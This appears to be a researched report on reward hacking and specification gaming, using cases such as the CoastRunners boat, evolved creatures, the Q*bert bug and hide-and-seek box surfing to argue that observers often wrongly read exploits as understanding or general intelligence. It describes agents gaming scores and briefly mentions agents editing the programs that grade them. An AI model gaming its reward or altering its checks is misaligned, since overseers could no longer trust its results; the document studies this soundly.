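# How observers mistake exploit-finding optimization for general intelligence

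## Optimizers, exploits and the step from behaviour to mind

An optimizer is a process that tries many candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one, and keeps or strengthens those that score higher. Evolutionary algorithms work this way, and so does reinforcement learning, a common method for training programs to play games. Sometimes the highest-scoring candidate earns its points through a flaw in the scoring rule or the environment and leaves the intended task undone. Researchers call this an exploit.

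Exploits can look very clever. People who watch one often conclude that the machine understood its situation, and some also conclude that it is broadly intelligent. Observers cannot see understanding or intelligence, and how well an exploit supports either conclusion depends a good deal on how the optimizer found it.

### The search loop

Evolutionary algorithms borrow replication, variation and selection from biology (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*). Suppose an engineer wants a gait for a legged robot. The program starts with a batch of controllers, nearly all useless, each a string of numbers that sets how the joints move. It runs every controller in a simulator and measures how far the robot gets before it falls. This measurement is the fitness function, which the program uses to rank the controllers automatically. The program then discards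 all but the controllers that travelled farthest, copies those, makes small random changes to the copies and runs the new batch. After enough rounds, the robot usually gets much farther than it did at the start.

The engineer wanted a controller that walks, but the program measures only the distance covered. A controller that covers the same distance by toppling forwards therefore scores as well as one that walks. Lehman and colleagues point out that evolution has no foresight, and that a loophole in the measure is often simpler to reach than the outcome the experimenter wanted. Exploits are therefore unsurprising, because a blind search for high scores will tend to find the easy ones first.

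Reinforcement learning works by a different mechanism but has much the same blind spot. The learner, called an agent, receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. In Pong, for example, the player slides a paddle up or down to return a ball. The network starts with random settings, so the paddle jitters. If it plays a hundred games and wins ten, one of the simpler algorithms makes every move from the ten won games slightly more probable in the situation where it occurred, and every move from the ninety lost games slightly less probable. Many good moves become less probable too, because they occurred in lost games. Over many thousands of games these errors average out, and the network learns to play competently.

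Learning to play this way depends little on understanding the game. If the pixels of the screen were scrambled in the same way for every frame, a person could no longer play, but a simple network in which every input connects to every unit would learn just as well as before, because its training never relied on the picture looking like a ball and two paddles. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), which announced a platform for training agents on games and websites, describes the standard procedure of the time as starting an agent from scratch and letting it "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials" while it learns to repeat whatever happened to bring reward.

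So neither kind of optimizer needs a representation of what the designer wanted. It needs a score. (A trained network may still come to hold some model of its environment, if having one raises the score. The loop does not demand it and does not forbid it.)

### CoastRunners

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported on an agent that they and their colleagues had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. Finishing quickly and scoring well go together well enough for human players, who are racing anyway. The researchers assumed the same would be true for a program and included the game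 in an internal benchmark for racing games.

The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon instead of racing. There it turned in a wide circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It didn't finish the race, but it scored 20 percent more than human players on average, which is also more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

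The boat's timing is striking. A person who played like this would have had to notice that the targets come back, learn roughly how long they take, and decide that the race was not worth running. The search loop can arrive at the same circle without doing any of this. In one plausible history, the boat steers at random into the lagoon and hits a target or two, and the points make the turns that led there more probable. Later attempts stay longer. Those that come round as the targets reappear collect more points than those that come round too early, so the training strengthens them in turn. After many attempts the circle is well timed, though no step involved any representation of a race.

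Clark and Amodei assumed that the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, so the 20 percent figure compares a program that was collecting points with people who were mostly trying to finish. The figure is a fair measure of how much scoring well differed from racing well, though it is poor evidence of who handles a boat better.

The agent's circling was partly a product of the course layout, even though it looks like a character trait of the agent. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand stories about unexpected machine behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) judge that the agent probably would not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the course had had no lagoon. They ran no experiment to test this, but the judgement is hard to dispute.

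### What researchers mean by reward hacking

Scoring well by means of an exploit is called reward hacking. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed it as one of five practical research problems. They illustrated it with an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and may simply close its eyes. They also imagined an agent that finds a programming fault that gives it enormous reward. For the agent, they wrote, "this is not a bug, but simply how the environment works". Designers call a strategy an exploit because it disappoints them, but the learning process treats it the same way as an honest solution, as a course of action that earned reward.

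Another name for the phenomenon is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare it to a student copying homework answers, and Lehman and colleagues compare it to lawyers finding loopholes. These comparisons can mislead, because the student knows what the teacher wanted and the lawyer knows what the law was for. Neither definition requires such knowledge, but a reader who remembers the student and forgets the definition will attribute a mind to the machine.

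*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines hacking without reference to the agent's beliefs. It considers two scoring rules, a true one that captures what the designer cares about and a proxy, the imperfect stand-in that the optimizer works on. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to poor results on the true rule. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. The paper proves that, across all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, this condition holds only if one of the two rules gives everything the same score. Almost any useful proxy is therefore open to hacking in principle.

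Recent work on AI agents that write and run their own commands again considers purpose when identifying exploits. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, includes an audit of cheating. The audit counts an exploit attempt only when the agent carries out an action and the commands themselves show its purpose, such as editing the program that collects the measurements. An agent's stated reasoning can support a finding but is never required, since models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. This standard is reasonable for an agent that leaves legible commands, but the boat left only its steering as evidence.

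Exploits also differ in where the flaw lies. In CoastRunners it lay in the score. The game ran as its makers had built it, but the points rewarded the wrong thing. In other cases the score is sensible and the flaw is in the environment. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) includes a clip from a classic console game in which an agent scores more by slipping through the walls of a level and moving right. Rewarding movement to the right may be a perfectly good rule in such a game, but the agent was not supposed to be able to pass through walls. A designer fixes the first kind of flaw by rewriting the score, and the second by patching the environment or adding the constraint that everyone had taken for granted. Dharna and colleagues, who draw this distinction, call the boundary fuzzy. CoastRunners shows why, since either rewarding a finished race or making the targets stay down once hit could have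 stopped the boat from circling. The distinction still has some use for someone judging the machine. Passing through a wall looks like discovering a secret about the world, and it probably tempts observers to infer insight more strongly than a boat going in circles does, though the same optimization process can produce both.

### Three claims about the boat

Someone who watches the lagoon footage might assert any of these:

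- The system found an exploit.
- The system understood the exploit.
- The system is generally capable.

To show that an optimizer found an exploit, we need to know the intended task, the score and how the optimizer behaved. We know all three for CoastRunners, and nobody disputes that the agent found an exploit. The word "found" no more implies a mind here than it does when we say that water found a crack.

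Understanding an exploit, in a sense that an experimenter can test, also requires a model of why it works that still guides action when conditions change. Researchers could check for such a model with a perturbation test. They could move the three targets to the far side of the lagoon, or double the time they take to reappear, and switch off further learning so that the agent cannot search afresh. A boat with a model of the mechanism would circle in the new place or wait for the targets to return, while one with only a learned habit would keep circling as before. A boat that steered towards the moved targets but failed to adjust to their slower return would have a model of part of the mechanism. Clark and Amodei reported no perturbation tests, so the claim that the boat understood its exploit has no direct support, and the account of its training given above explains the circling without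 assuming understanding.

An observer who credits the agent with understanding may also mean that it knew people wanted a race and cheated. Dharna and colleagues deny this of some agents that farmed points in another game, writing that the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". They cite no test, but one is hardly needed for agents of this type, because the training supplied only a game and a score, and neither included the designers' wishes.

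General intelligence is the ability to reach goals or learn new skills across many different environments, and researchers have proposed formal measures of it. In this report, a narrow system is one trained for a single task or environment, with no demonstrated ability outside it. OpenAI gave AlphaGo as an example in 2016. DeepMind's program had just beaten a world champion at the board game Go, but it couldn't play a different board game after being told the rules. Showing that a system is general therefore requires testing it in other environments, since a higher score in the same environment is not evidence of generality.

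Universe, OpenAI's platform for training and testing agents, had a thousand environments at its release. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told MIT Technology Review that an agent that did well across its tasks would show that it "can understand what it needs to do". This argument from breadth has some force, but for many of the games Universe took its reward from the on-screen score. The CoastRunners report, published sixteen days after the platform's release, described an agent that scored very well by circling a lagoon instead of finishing the race. Breadth has to mean success at many intended tasks, because an agent could in principle get high scores in many games by exploiting the scoring in each.

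Two years later, OpenAI's Retro Contest gave an idea of how narrow such agents were by testing learning algorithms on Sonic the Hedgehog levels they had never met. The algorithms got about 18 hours of play on each new level. Human players got two hours of practice on the training levels and one hour on each test level, and scored significantly higher. Practice on other levels nearly doubled one algorithm's performance, but it still scored far below the human players. The algorithms fell short even though the new levels were much closer to the training levels than Sonic is to a boat game. These were the learning algorithms of 2018, and the result does not carry over to systems built since.

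Observers make a mistake when they move from one claim to the next without new evidence. A system that finds an exploit may or may not understand it, and a system that does understand it might understand nothing else.

Exploiting a flawed reward can be a sign of a more capable agent. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing model size, action resolution, observation noise and training time. The more capable agents often exploited the flaws more, getting higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards, and in some cases their behaviour changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold. But capability in these experiments means being better at optimizing a given task. The study did not test the agents on other tasks, so its results give no reason to expect that they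 would have done well on them.

Observers can also make the reverse mistake and read exploits as proof of stupidity. Someone who has learned how the search loop works may start to dismiss every odd success as a glitch, and deny understanding as automatically as others grant it. AlphaGo's Move 37, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, shows the risk. David Silver of DeepMind, whose recollection Dharna and colleagues reprint, says Go players were so shocked that they "thought that maybe the operator had made a mistake". The move helped win the game, and human players have since adopted such play. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the undesirable exploits on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. Whether a surprising solution counts as brilliant or as cheating depends on whether the designers specified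 the task correctly.

Denial by default is even harder to defend when a system receives its task in words. The network that steered the boat had no input that could have taught it that people wanted a race. An agent that reads an instruction and then edits the program that grades it did have information about what people wanted, and only investigation can show whether it used that information.

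## Case reports of exploits found by narrow systems

Much of what researchers know about exploits comes from stories. An experimenter notices a suspiciously good score, watches a recording, finds the loophole, closes it and continues the study. The loophole seldom appears in the published paper. Two collections have recorded such stories.

Lehman and colleagues compiled the older collection by writing to mailing lists for evolutionary algorithm researchers. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, a selection they call "greatest hits". The accounts are first-hand, and the people behind each chosen submission became co-authors.

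The sequel by Dharna and colleagues, published in August 2026, covers machine learning in general. The team posted a call on social media and in their own networks, and also approached researchers who they thought had a good story. They asked anyone who offered a second-hand story to name someone who could tell it first-hand. Sixteen of the 26 accounts are new and come from the scientists themselves. The other ten come from interviews, papers and blog posts, and a supplement lists the source of each. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both collections, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

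In both cases, the team checked by going back to the people involved, and neither team describes rerunning an experiment. That is enough to establish that an exploit happened, but details can change in retelling, as they did in two of the cases below.

### Toppling, crawling and sliding

In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks, each with a small neural network that set the torque at its joints. An evolutionary algorithm altered both body and network from one generation to the next. Sims wanted creatures that could travel over land, so he scored each one by its average ground speed during a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion, but according to Lehman and colleagues, they evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, and some added a somersault to keep moving.

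If a stiff pole topples while its foot stays put, its centre lands about half the pole's height away from where it started, so over a fixed ten seconds a pole twice as tall has twice the average speed. Any mutation that adds height raises the score a little, so selection can favour taller bodies generation after generation without the search representing gravity at all. Walking is harder to reach through small improvements at the start, because several joints have to push in the right order before the creature gets anywhere, and an almost right order may score no better than a wrong one.

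Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before measuring it. Peter Krcah, who later bred creatures to jump, found that closing one loophole can expose another. He first scored the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures grew into towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold because those creatures had become a heavy head on a long thin pole. The pole kicked off from the ground, and as the head fell, the foot swung up into the air.

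A six-legged robot produced a strange gait in a 2015 study by Antoine Cully and colleagues. They wanted a large stock of different ways to walk, so that a damaged robot could quickly find one that still worked. They used an algorithm called MAP-Elites to fill a grid in which each cell stood for one combination of six numbers, the fractions of time that each foot touched the ground. The program randomly altered a stored controller, ran it in a simulator, measured the six fractions and filed the controller in the matching cell. If the cell already held a controller, the program kept the faster one.

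The cell for zero contact on all six feet, which the team expected to stay empty, ended up holding a robot that had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows. This could happen because the filing rule stores the first controller that fits an empty cell, even if it merely tips the robot over and thrashes. Any variant that thrashes a little faster then replaces it.

The humanoid that slides on its hips came from a related method in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which uses reinforcement learning and also aims to collect many different behaviours that all score well. Trials with simulated humanoids normally end as soon as the torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Sumeet Batra and his colleagues removed that rule to see which gaits would turn up. They told Dharna and colleagues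 that the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and each foot almost never touching the ground.

Dharna and colleagues take the resemblance between the two robots as support for the claim that "creativity, and even mischief, are the rule and not the exception". The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams chose to vary foot contact and used algorithms built to explore the full range, including no contact at all. Batra's team had also just removed the rule that kept the humanoid upright.

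Lehman and colleagues list the elbow walk among legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, while the sequel to their collection lists it as an example of reward hacking. The robot's behaviour is the same in both, so whether it counts as an exploit depends on what the reader thinks the researchers had asked for.

### A circuit that picked up radio

Exploits also occur outside simulators. In an experiment published in 2002, which Dharna and colleagues retell, Jon Bird and his colleague Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a real electronic circuit. They wanted a 25,000-cycle-per-second oscillator, a circuit that turns a power supply into a regular wave. The algorithm could open and close switches on a board that connected transistors and other parts. To make the problem harder, they left out capacitors, which normally set such a circuit's timing.

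The score had three parts. A circuit earned some points for producing any measurable signal, more for coming close to the target frequency, and more again for holding it steady. The first part was meant as a stepping stone. One circuit reached a nearly perfect score, but when the researchers connected an oscilloscope, they saw a rapidly fluctuating frequency. The circuit was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using the board's copper tracks as an antenna, instead of generating its own wave.

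The scoring rule rewarded each step towards the radio. Any output earned points, even noise, so selection favoured circuits that amplified whatever reached them, including stray radio signals. The test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and some of the stray signals were stable enough over that time to score well. The algorithm had no concept of radio, but the board happened to work as an antenna and the test was too short to distinguish a received signal from a generated one.

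Adrian Thompson's experiment with an evolved chip, which is easily confused with the radio experiment, shows how much such a solution can depend on the conditions in which it evolved. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations he had one that did so perfectly. According to Lehman and colleagues, it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. It performed worse when Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit.

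### The Q*bert bug

Q*bert is an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play it and seven other games with an evolution strategy, a type of evolutionary algorithm that dates from the 1970s. A network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, its parameters, turned the most recent screen images into a joystick movement. In each round the program made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to the parameters of each copy, let every copy play one game and ranked the copies by score. It then shifted the original network in the direction of the noise that had produced the 50 best:

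θ(new) = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here θ is the network's parameters, ε₁ is the noise that produced the best copy, ε₂ is the noise that produced the second best, and so on. The weights w are larger for better copies, and σ sets the size of the step. The game affects this formula only through the ranking, so the formula contains no information about why a copy scored well.

One trained network repeatedly waited until an enemy was next to it and then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. In the original paper, the player loses a life each time but earns enough points from the kill to gain another. Lehman and colleagues instead describe a known bug that keeps the game from counting the jump as a lost life, although Patryk Chrabaszcz and Frank Hutter co-wrote both papers. The discrepancy affects how to classify the case, because the player makes a worthwhile trade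 within the rules in the first account and exploits a fault in the program in the second.

In the more famous exploit, the player completes the first level and then hops about, seemingly at random. For a reason the researchers could not identify, the game does not move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms blink and the score climbs to almost a million, where the previous best had been around 24,000. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

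The original paper also reports how often the exploit failed. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the network in 30 games, each beginning with a random number of idle moves, up to 30. It scored low in 22 of them. Its average score was about 263,000, consistent with eight games near a million and 22 low ones. The other two training runs with the same settings averaged about 16,700 and 5,100, far too low for the bug to have played a part. One training run in three found the exploit, and the resulting network triggered it in roughly one game in four. A player who understood how to trigger the bug could presumably still do so after a short wait at the start.

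Lehman and colleagues leave out the 22 failures when they retell the case, so their readers see a program that discovered a secret nobody had noticed in decades. The original paper describes a network that stumbles into the secret some of the time. It also describes a kind of failure that people don't collect stories about. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the player trained with the same method dives to the bottom, shoots left and right, does not react as its oxygen runs out, and dies.

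### Box surfing

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a harder case because its agents behaved more flexibly. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train two teams against each other in a simulated environment. After a preparation phase, the hiders earned +1 at each time step when all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, but they got no reward directly for using them.

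Each team developed new strategies in response to the other's. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and by about 110 million, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the playground and locking them there. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the hiders' shelter.

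Seekers could ride boxes because of how the designers had implemented movement. An agent moved by applying a force to its own body, and the simulator applied this force whether or not the agent was on the ground. Grabbing an object bound the agent to it, so a seeker that stood on a box, grabbed it and pushed itself forward took the box along. A person on a crate cannot do this because they have nothing to push against. Dharna and colleagues call the riding a bug in the physics simulator, though according to the original explanation it followed from the way agents exerted force.

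A seeker could begin to surf by accident. Moving and grabbing were two of its three kinds of action, and it could do both at once. The 380 million games, at 240 time steps each, come to about 90 billion time steps. In that many steps, some seekers will climb a ramp with a box beside it, land on the box and move while grabbing it. If the box then slides until the hiders are in view, the reward strengthens the actions that led there.

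This explains how training could find the trick without insight, but it does not settle what the trained agents had learned. The walls and objects varied from game to game, so a fixed sequence of moves would not have worked. The agents had to respond to where the ramp and the box were, which is more than the Q*bert network needed to do. They may have had a modest model of how boxes move. Baker and colleagues go further and write that agents "intentionally change their environment to suit their needs", but the behaviour they describe would look the same whether or not it was intentional.

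### The hallucinated Oracle

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 with thousands of odd rules. In one standard test, an agent must find the Oracle, a character several levels down. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching her and nothing before that, so an agent that begins by acting at random almost never gets feedback to learn from. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used a language model, Llama 2, to supply extra feedback. They showed it pairs of short messages from the game and asked which it preferred, then trained a second program on its answers to score every message. The agent then learned by reinforcement from both these scores and the Oracle reward.

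The original paper reports that the agent succeeded in about 30 percent of games, while Dharna and colleagues give 40 percent. No earlier method had made real progress on the task without copying human players. But according to the later account, recordings showed the agent staying on the first level and hunting for a monster called the yellow mold. It killed and ate the mold, which makes a NetHack character hallucinate. During the hallucination, every monster on the screen changes its appearance at random at each step. The success check only tested whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so the agent got its 50 points when a monster beside it happened to take on her appearance.

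A hallucinating agent can get the reward just by waiting next to a monster. As an illustration, suppose the game chose evenly among 400 appearances. The monster would look like the Oracle at least once in 400 steps with probability 1 − (399/400)⁴⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The agent also doesn't need a plan to eat its first mold. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained only on the message scores killed more monsters and survived longer than agents trained on the game's own score. Killing more and living longer give an agent more chances to eat something odd. Once a hallucination has led to the reward, training makes the agent more likely to eat molds and wait again.

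The language model had presumably been trained on a good deal of text about NetHack, but it only compared messages before the agent's training began and chose none of the agent's actions. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the extra feedback strengthened the search, so that it got to rare parts of the game that earlier agents never reached. That explanation fits the record of earlier failures and doesn't require anyone to have thought of the trick. The trained agent had learned that molds lead to reward, which it could use in different dungeons, since NetHack generates a new one for each game and the mold is not always in the same place. Learning this is much less than knowing that a hallucination could satisfy the success check.

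Dharna and colleagues write in their abstract that the agent sought hallucinations "to feign success". But the agent, like the boat in CoastRunners, was guided only by its reward, and nothing marked that reward as false.

### "Mischief" and "creativity"

Words like "feign" appear throughout both collections. Lehman and colleagues write of robots in a video game that learned to wiggle up vertical walls that "evolution figured out how to do something that should have been impossible". They attribute the tricks of a program-repair algorithm to "creative mischief". In one of these tricks, the algorithm was asked to sort numbers and returned an empty list, which passed because the test counted an empty list as sorted. Elsewhere in the collection, they write that creatures "cheat" and that evolution has an "agenda", but they put those words in quotation marks themselves.

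The same researchers say they do not mean this literally. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution lacks both foresight and the "intentionality of human creativity". The call for stories that led to the sequel contains the sentence "To anthropomorphize, it can seem mischievous or clever at times". In their discussion, Dharna and colleagues state that optimization "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole". They also reprint an interview in which Martin Riedmiller, whose team trained a controller for a fusion reactor, makes the same point. His controller used magnetic coils that no engineer would have used for that purpose, because doing so strained the machine. He says it was exploiting whatever it could "without the notion of whether it's a bug or whether it's intended".

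These disclaimers are clear, but they appear pages away from the stories, so someone who reads only the story of the wall-walking robots sees the verb "figured out" without the disclaimer.

The researchers do argue for the word "creativity." Lehman and colleagues use what they call the standard definition, under which something is creative if it is original and effective. They argue that it would be parochial to deny that evolution is creative when we would call a person creative for inventing the same things. Under this definition, only the product matters. David Silver of DeepMind makes a similar case based on the process, in remarks reprinted by Dharna and colleagues. He says that a program that plays against itself keeps trying variations and building on those that work, and that millions of "micro discoveries" can add up to an idea that no human player had thought of.

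The best example in either collection comes from quantum physics. In 2014 Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled simulated optical equipment at random, calculated what each arrangement would do, and kept the useful arrangements as parts for later ones. He was looking for entangled states of light with as many dimensions as possible. With two sources, each able to supply three dimensions, he thought the limit was 3 × 3 = 9, but the program found a state with ten. Krenn
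needed several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, to understand how. The program had found a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn had not known and that nobody had connected with this kind of entanglement. Krenn says the resulting paper was unusual because none of its authors had invented its central idea.

Krenn's program is creative if "creative" means original and effective. But the program produced an arrangement and a number, and the understanding came from Krenn and Zeilinger, who worked out why the arrangement succeeded and then applied the principle to other cases by hand. A product can therefore be creative in this sense even if whatever produced it didn't understand it.

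The definition is also ambiguous when applied to exploits. Sims's toppling creatures were certainly original, but whether they were effective depends on whether the word means scoring well or moving well on land. Nearly every exploit is creative in the first sense and hardly any in the second. Both collections tend to use the first sense, which is reasonable given their aim of warning colleagues about what a search can turn up.

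### How the stories were selected

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that exploits happen without insight, but claims about how often they happen need a different kind of evidence. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their stories that surprise is common in digital evolution, and the sequel's "rule and not the exception" is the same type of claim. Both teams asked only for surprising stories and can't say how many experiments ran without incident, so they can't calculate a rate. The older collection does suggest surveying researchers about how often their programs surprise them, which would be a start.

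Ordinary publishing distorts the record in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues explain that papers conventionally report only the final, successful experiments. A researcher who finds an exploit usually treats it as a nuisance, fixes it and leaves it out. Exploits could therefore be more common than the literature suggests, even though the famous ones are unusually vivid.

The failures missing from these reports matter for judging what a machine understood. The Q*bert exploit turned up in one training run out of three and then worked in one game out of four, which looks much more like luck than an exploit that works every time. We know these figures because Chrabaszcz and colleagues published a table of all their runs. For most of the other cases, the collections give no such figures. Surprise also depends on what the researchers expected, so a team that had expected the elbow walk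 would have had no story to send in.

The case reports also lack controls such as a perturbation test, which for the seekers that surfed on boxes would mean changing how boxes move. The researchers had other goals, and they usually patched the environment and trained again. Retraining shows whether a search can find another route to a high score, but not what the original network understood about the first route.

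## Documented misreadings by experts, raters and the press

Most of the researchers in these case reports found the loophole themselves, so few of the reports include a mistaken conclusion that anyone held for long. The evidence of misreading therefore has to come from other cases, which involve a horse in Berlin, two famous board game matches, a robot simulation and three episodes with language models. Nobody has since documented a misreading as thoroughly as the horse's investigators did.

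### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching his horse Hans much as he would have taught a child. He used wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters, and rewarded correct answers with bread and carrots. By 1904 Hans was answering questions in public with taps of his hoof. He seemed to add, multiply, spell, work out the weekday of a date and pick out the wrong note in a chord.

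In the introduction to *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the psychologist Carl Stumpf, who directed the investigation, recalls that many well-informed people believed in the horse's intelligence. Schillings, a zoologist and explorer, arrived as a sceptic, got correct answers himself and began bringing new guests every day. Other zoologists were receptive because Darwin had led them to expect animal minds to resemble human ones. Educators admired the teaching method.

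In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, met to find out whether Wilhelm von Osten was using tricks to make his horse, Clever Hans, answer questions. They watched different parts of his body, with one man assigned to his head and another to his right hand, and saw no signals. Their report ruled out deliberate signals and unintentional ones "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many readers concluded that the group had certified a thinking horse, though it had only ruled out the signals its members knew about.

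Hans had done badly in one of the group's own tests. Schillings gave the horse a number and left, and then von Osten, who did not know the number, asked for a sum that used it. In most of the five trials Hans tapped the original number instead of the answer. Schillings had worded his instruction confusingly in two trials, which the group recorded as a possible reason for the errors.

Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, ran better tests that October and November. He showed the horse, Hans, number cards, alternating trials in which the questioner knew the number with trials in which nobody present could see the card, so that neither fatigue nor strange surroundings could explain a difference. Hans got 98 percent right when the questioner knew the number and 8 percent when nobody did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that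 only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 of 31 when the men repeated the problems knowing the answers. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right 89 percent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 percent when he could not.

The horse evidently needed to see someone who knew the answer. Pfungst noticed that von Osten leaned forward very slightly after asking a question, and jerked his head up slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans began tapping at the lean and stopped at the jerk. Other questioners made the same movements without knowing it, and so did Pfungst. Once he had learned to control them, he could make Hans tap any number without asking a question. This is the strongest evidence, because it shows that the movements alone were enough to control the tapping.

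Hans had learned the difficult skill of detecting movements that a professional circus manager missed. But he got bread for the right number of taps whether he counted or watched the questioner, and watching was within a horse's abilities.

Von Osten believed that Hans could hear the questions he spoke silently in his head. He tested this by blocking the supposed sound with a placard or ear-muffs, and Hans failed in 19 of 20 trials. Hans succeeded in all 28 trials in which the sound could supposedly reach him. These results fit von Osten's theory, but Pfungst's tests showed it was wrong. Hans answered Pfungst correctly with his ears covered, and did equally well when Pfungst asked nothing, even silently. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Presumably von Osten moved differently when he expected the horse to fail.

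Pfungst's record is very good for its age. He gives numbers of trials, counts the unclear ones separately and admits that his colleagues' first attempts to time von Osten's head movements gave contradictory results. Later writers have been less careful. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* attributes the figures of 89 and 6 percent to the experiment on whether von Osten knew the answer, but they come from the one with blinders. The error matters little because both experiments support the same conclusion. The case changed how scientists run experiments in which the experimenter interacts with the subject, according to the Center for Inquiry (2013), but other "clever" animals, such as the Elberfeld horses, still became famous soon afterwards.

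### Strange moves by Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a six-game rematch against IBM's computer Deep Blue. He was winning the first game when Deep Blue's 44th move baffled him, and IBM's team resigned at once. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, later explained the move to the writer Nate Silver and again in a radio story, *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014). The program had been working out how to prolong the game, but at the last second a bug made it play a random move instead. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. In a passage that Andy Boyd of the University of Houston quotes, Silver argues that Kasparov decided "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence".

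Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that he could have drawn, and never won another game in the match. Campbell suggests that Kasparov had come to overestimate Deep Blue and assumed it would not make a mistake that allowed a draw, but says he doesn't know whether this is true. When Kasparov's aide, Mig Greengard, asked him about the idea, Greengard reported, Kasparov called it ridiculous and said the odd move had no effect on his later play. Greengard says the damage came during the second game, when Kasparov set the sort of trap that computers always fell for and Deep Blue played a very strong move instead. When Deep Blue later left him a way to draw, Kasparov didn't look for it because he thought a computer would never allow one.

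Neither man is a neutral witness. Their accounts conflict over the bug, but in both, Kasparov believed the machine was more reliable than it was. If Greengard is right, one good move was enough to make Kasparov overestimate the machine, even without a bug.

The press often simplified the story. TIME repeated a claim that the bug had changed the momentum of the match. Klint Finley, in Wired in 2012, seems to have confused two moves. He quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praising a refined move "of defending while ahead" and then attributes that move to the bug. Deep Blue was far behind when it played its random move, so Seirawan almost certainly meant another one. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* is more cautious and treats the bug's effect on the match as speculation. It also notes that IBM withheld the computer's detailed logs until after it had retired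 the machine. The move is on record, but the evidence for the bug is mainly a designer's recollection, and the bug's effect on Kasparov remains disputed.

AlphaGo's Move 37 drew the opposite reaction in 2016, when some Go players thought it was an operator's mistake. Players learn early to make a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played one on the fifth. The move also puzzled the people who had built the program. Marc Lanctot, who was watching in DeepMind's London office, told Dharna et al. that the colleague explaining the match paused in surprise, and that the people in the room spent the next hour or two guessing at AlphaGo's plan.

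Experts in other games have also mistaken strong play for weak play. The poker program Libratus, which did very well, sometimes bet many times the value of the pot. Its designer, Noam Brown, says that top players had long neglected such bets because they associated them with bad players. The program Diplodocus also did very well in the board game Diplomacy. It played Germany as a naval power, which leaves the country's western border exposed, but most opponents playing France did not attack because they thought a German fleet was no threat to them.

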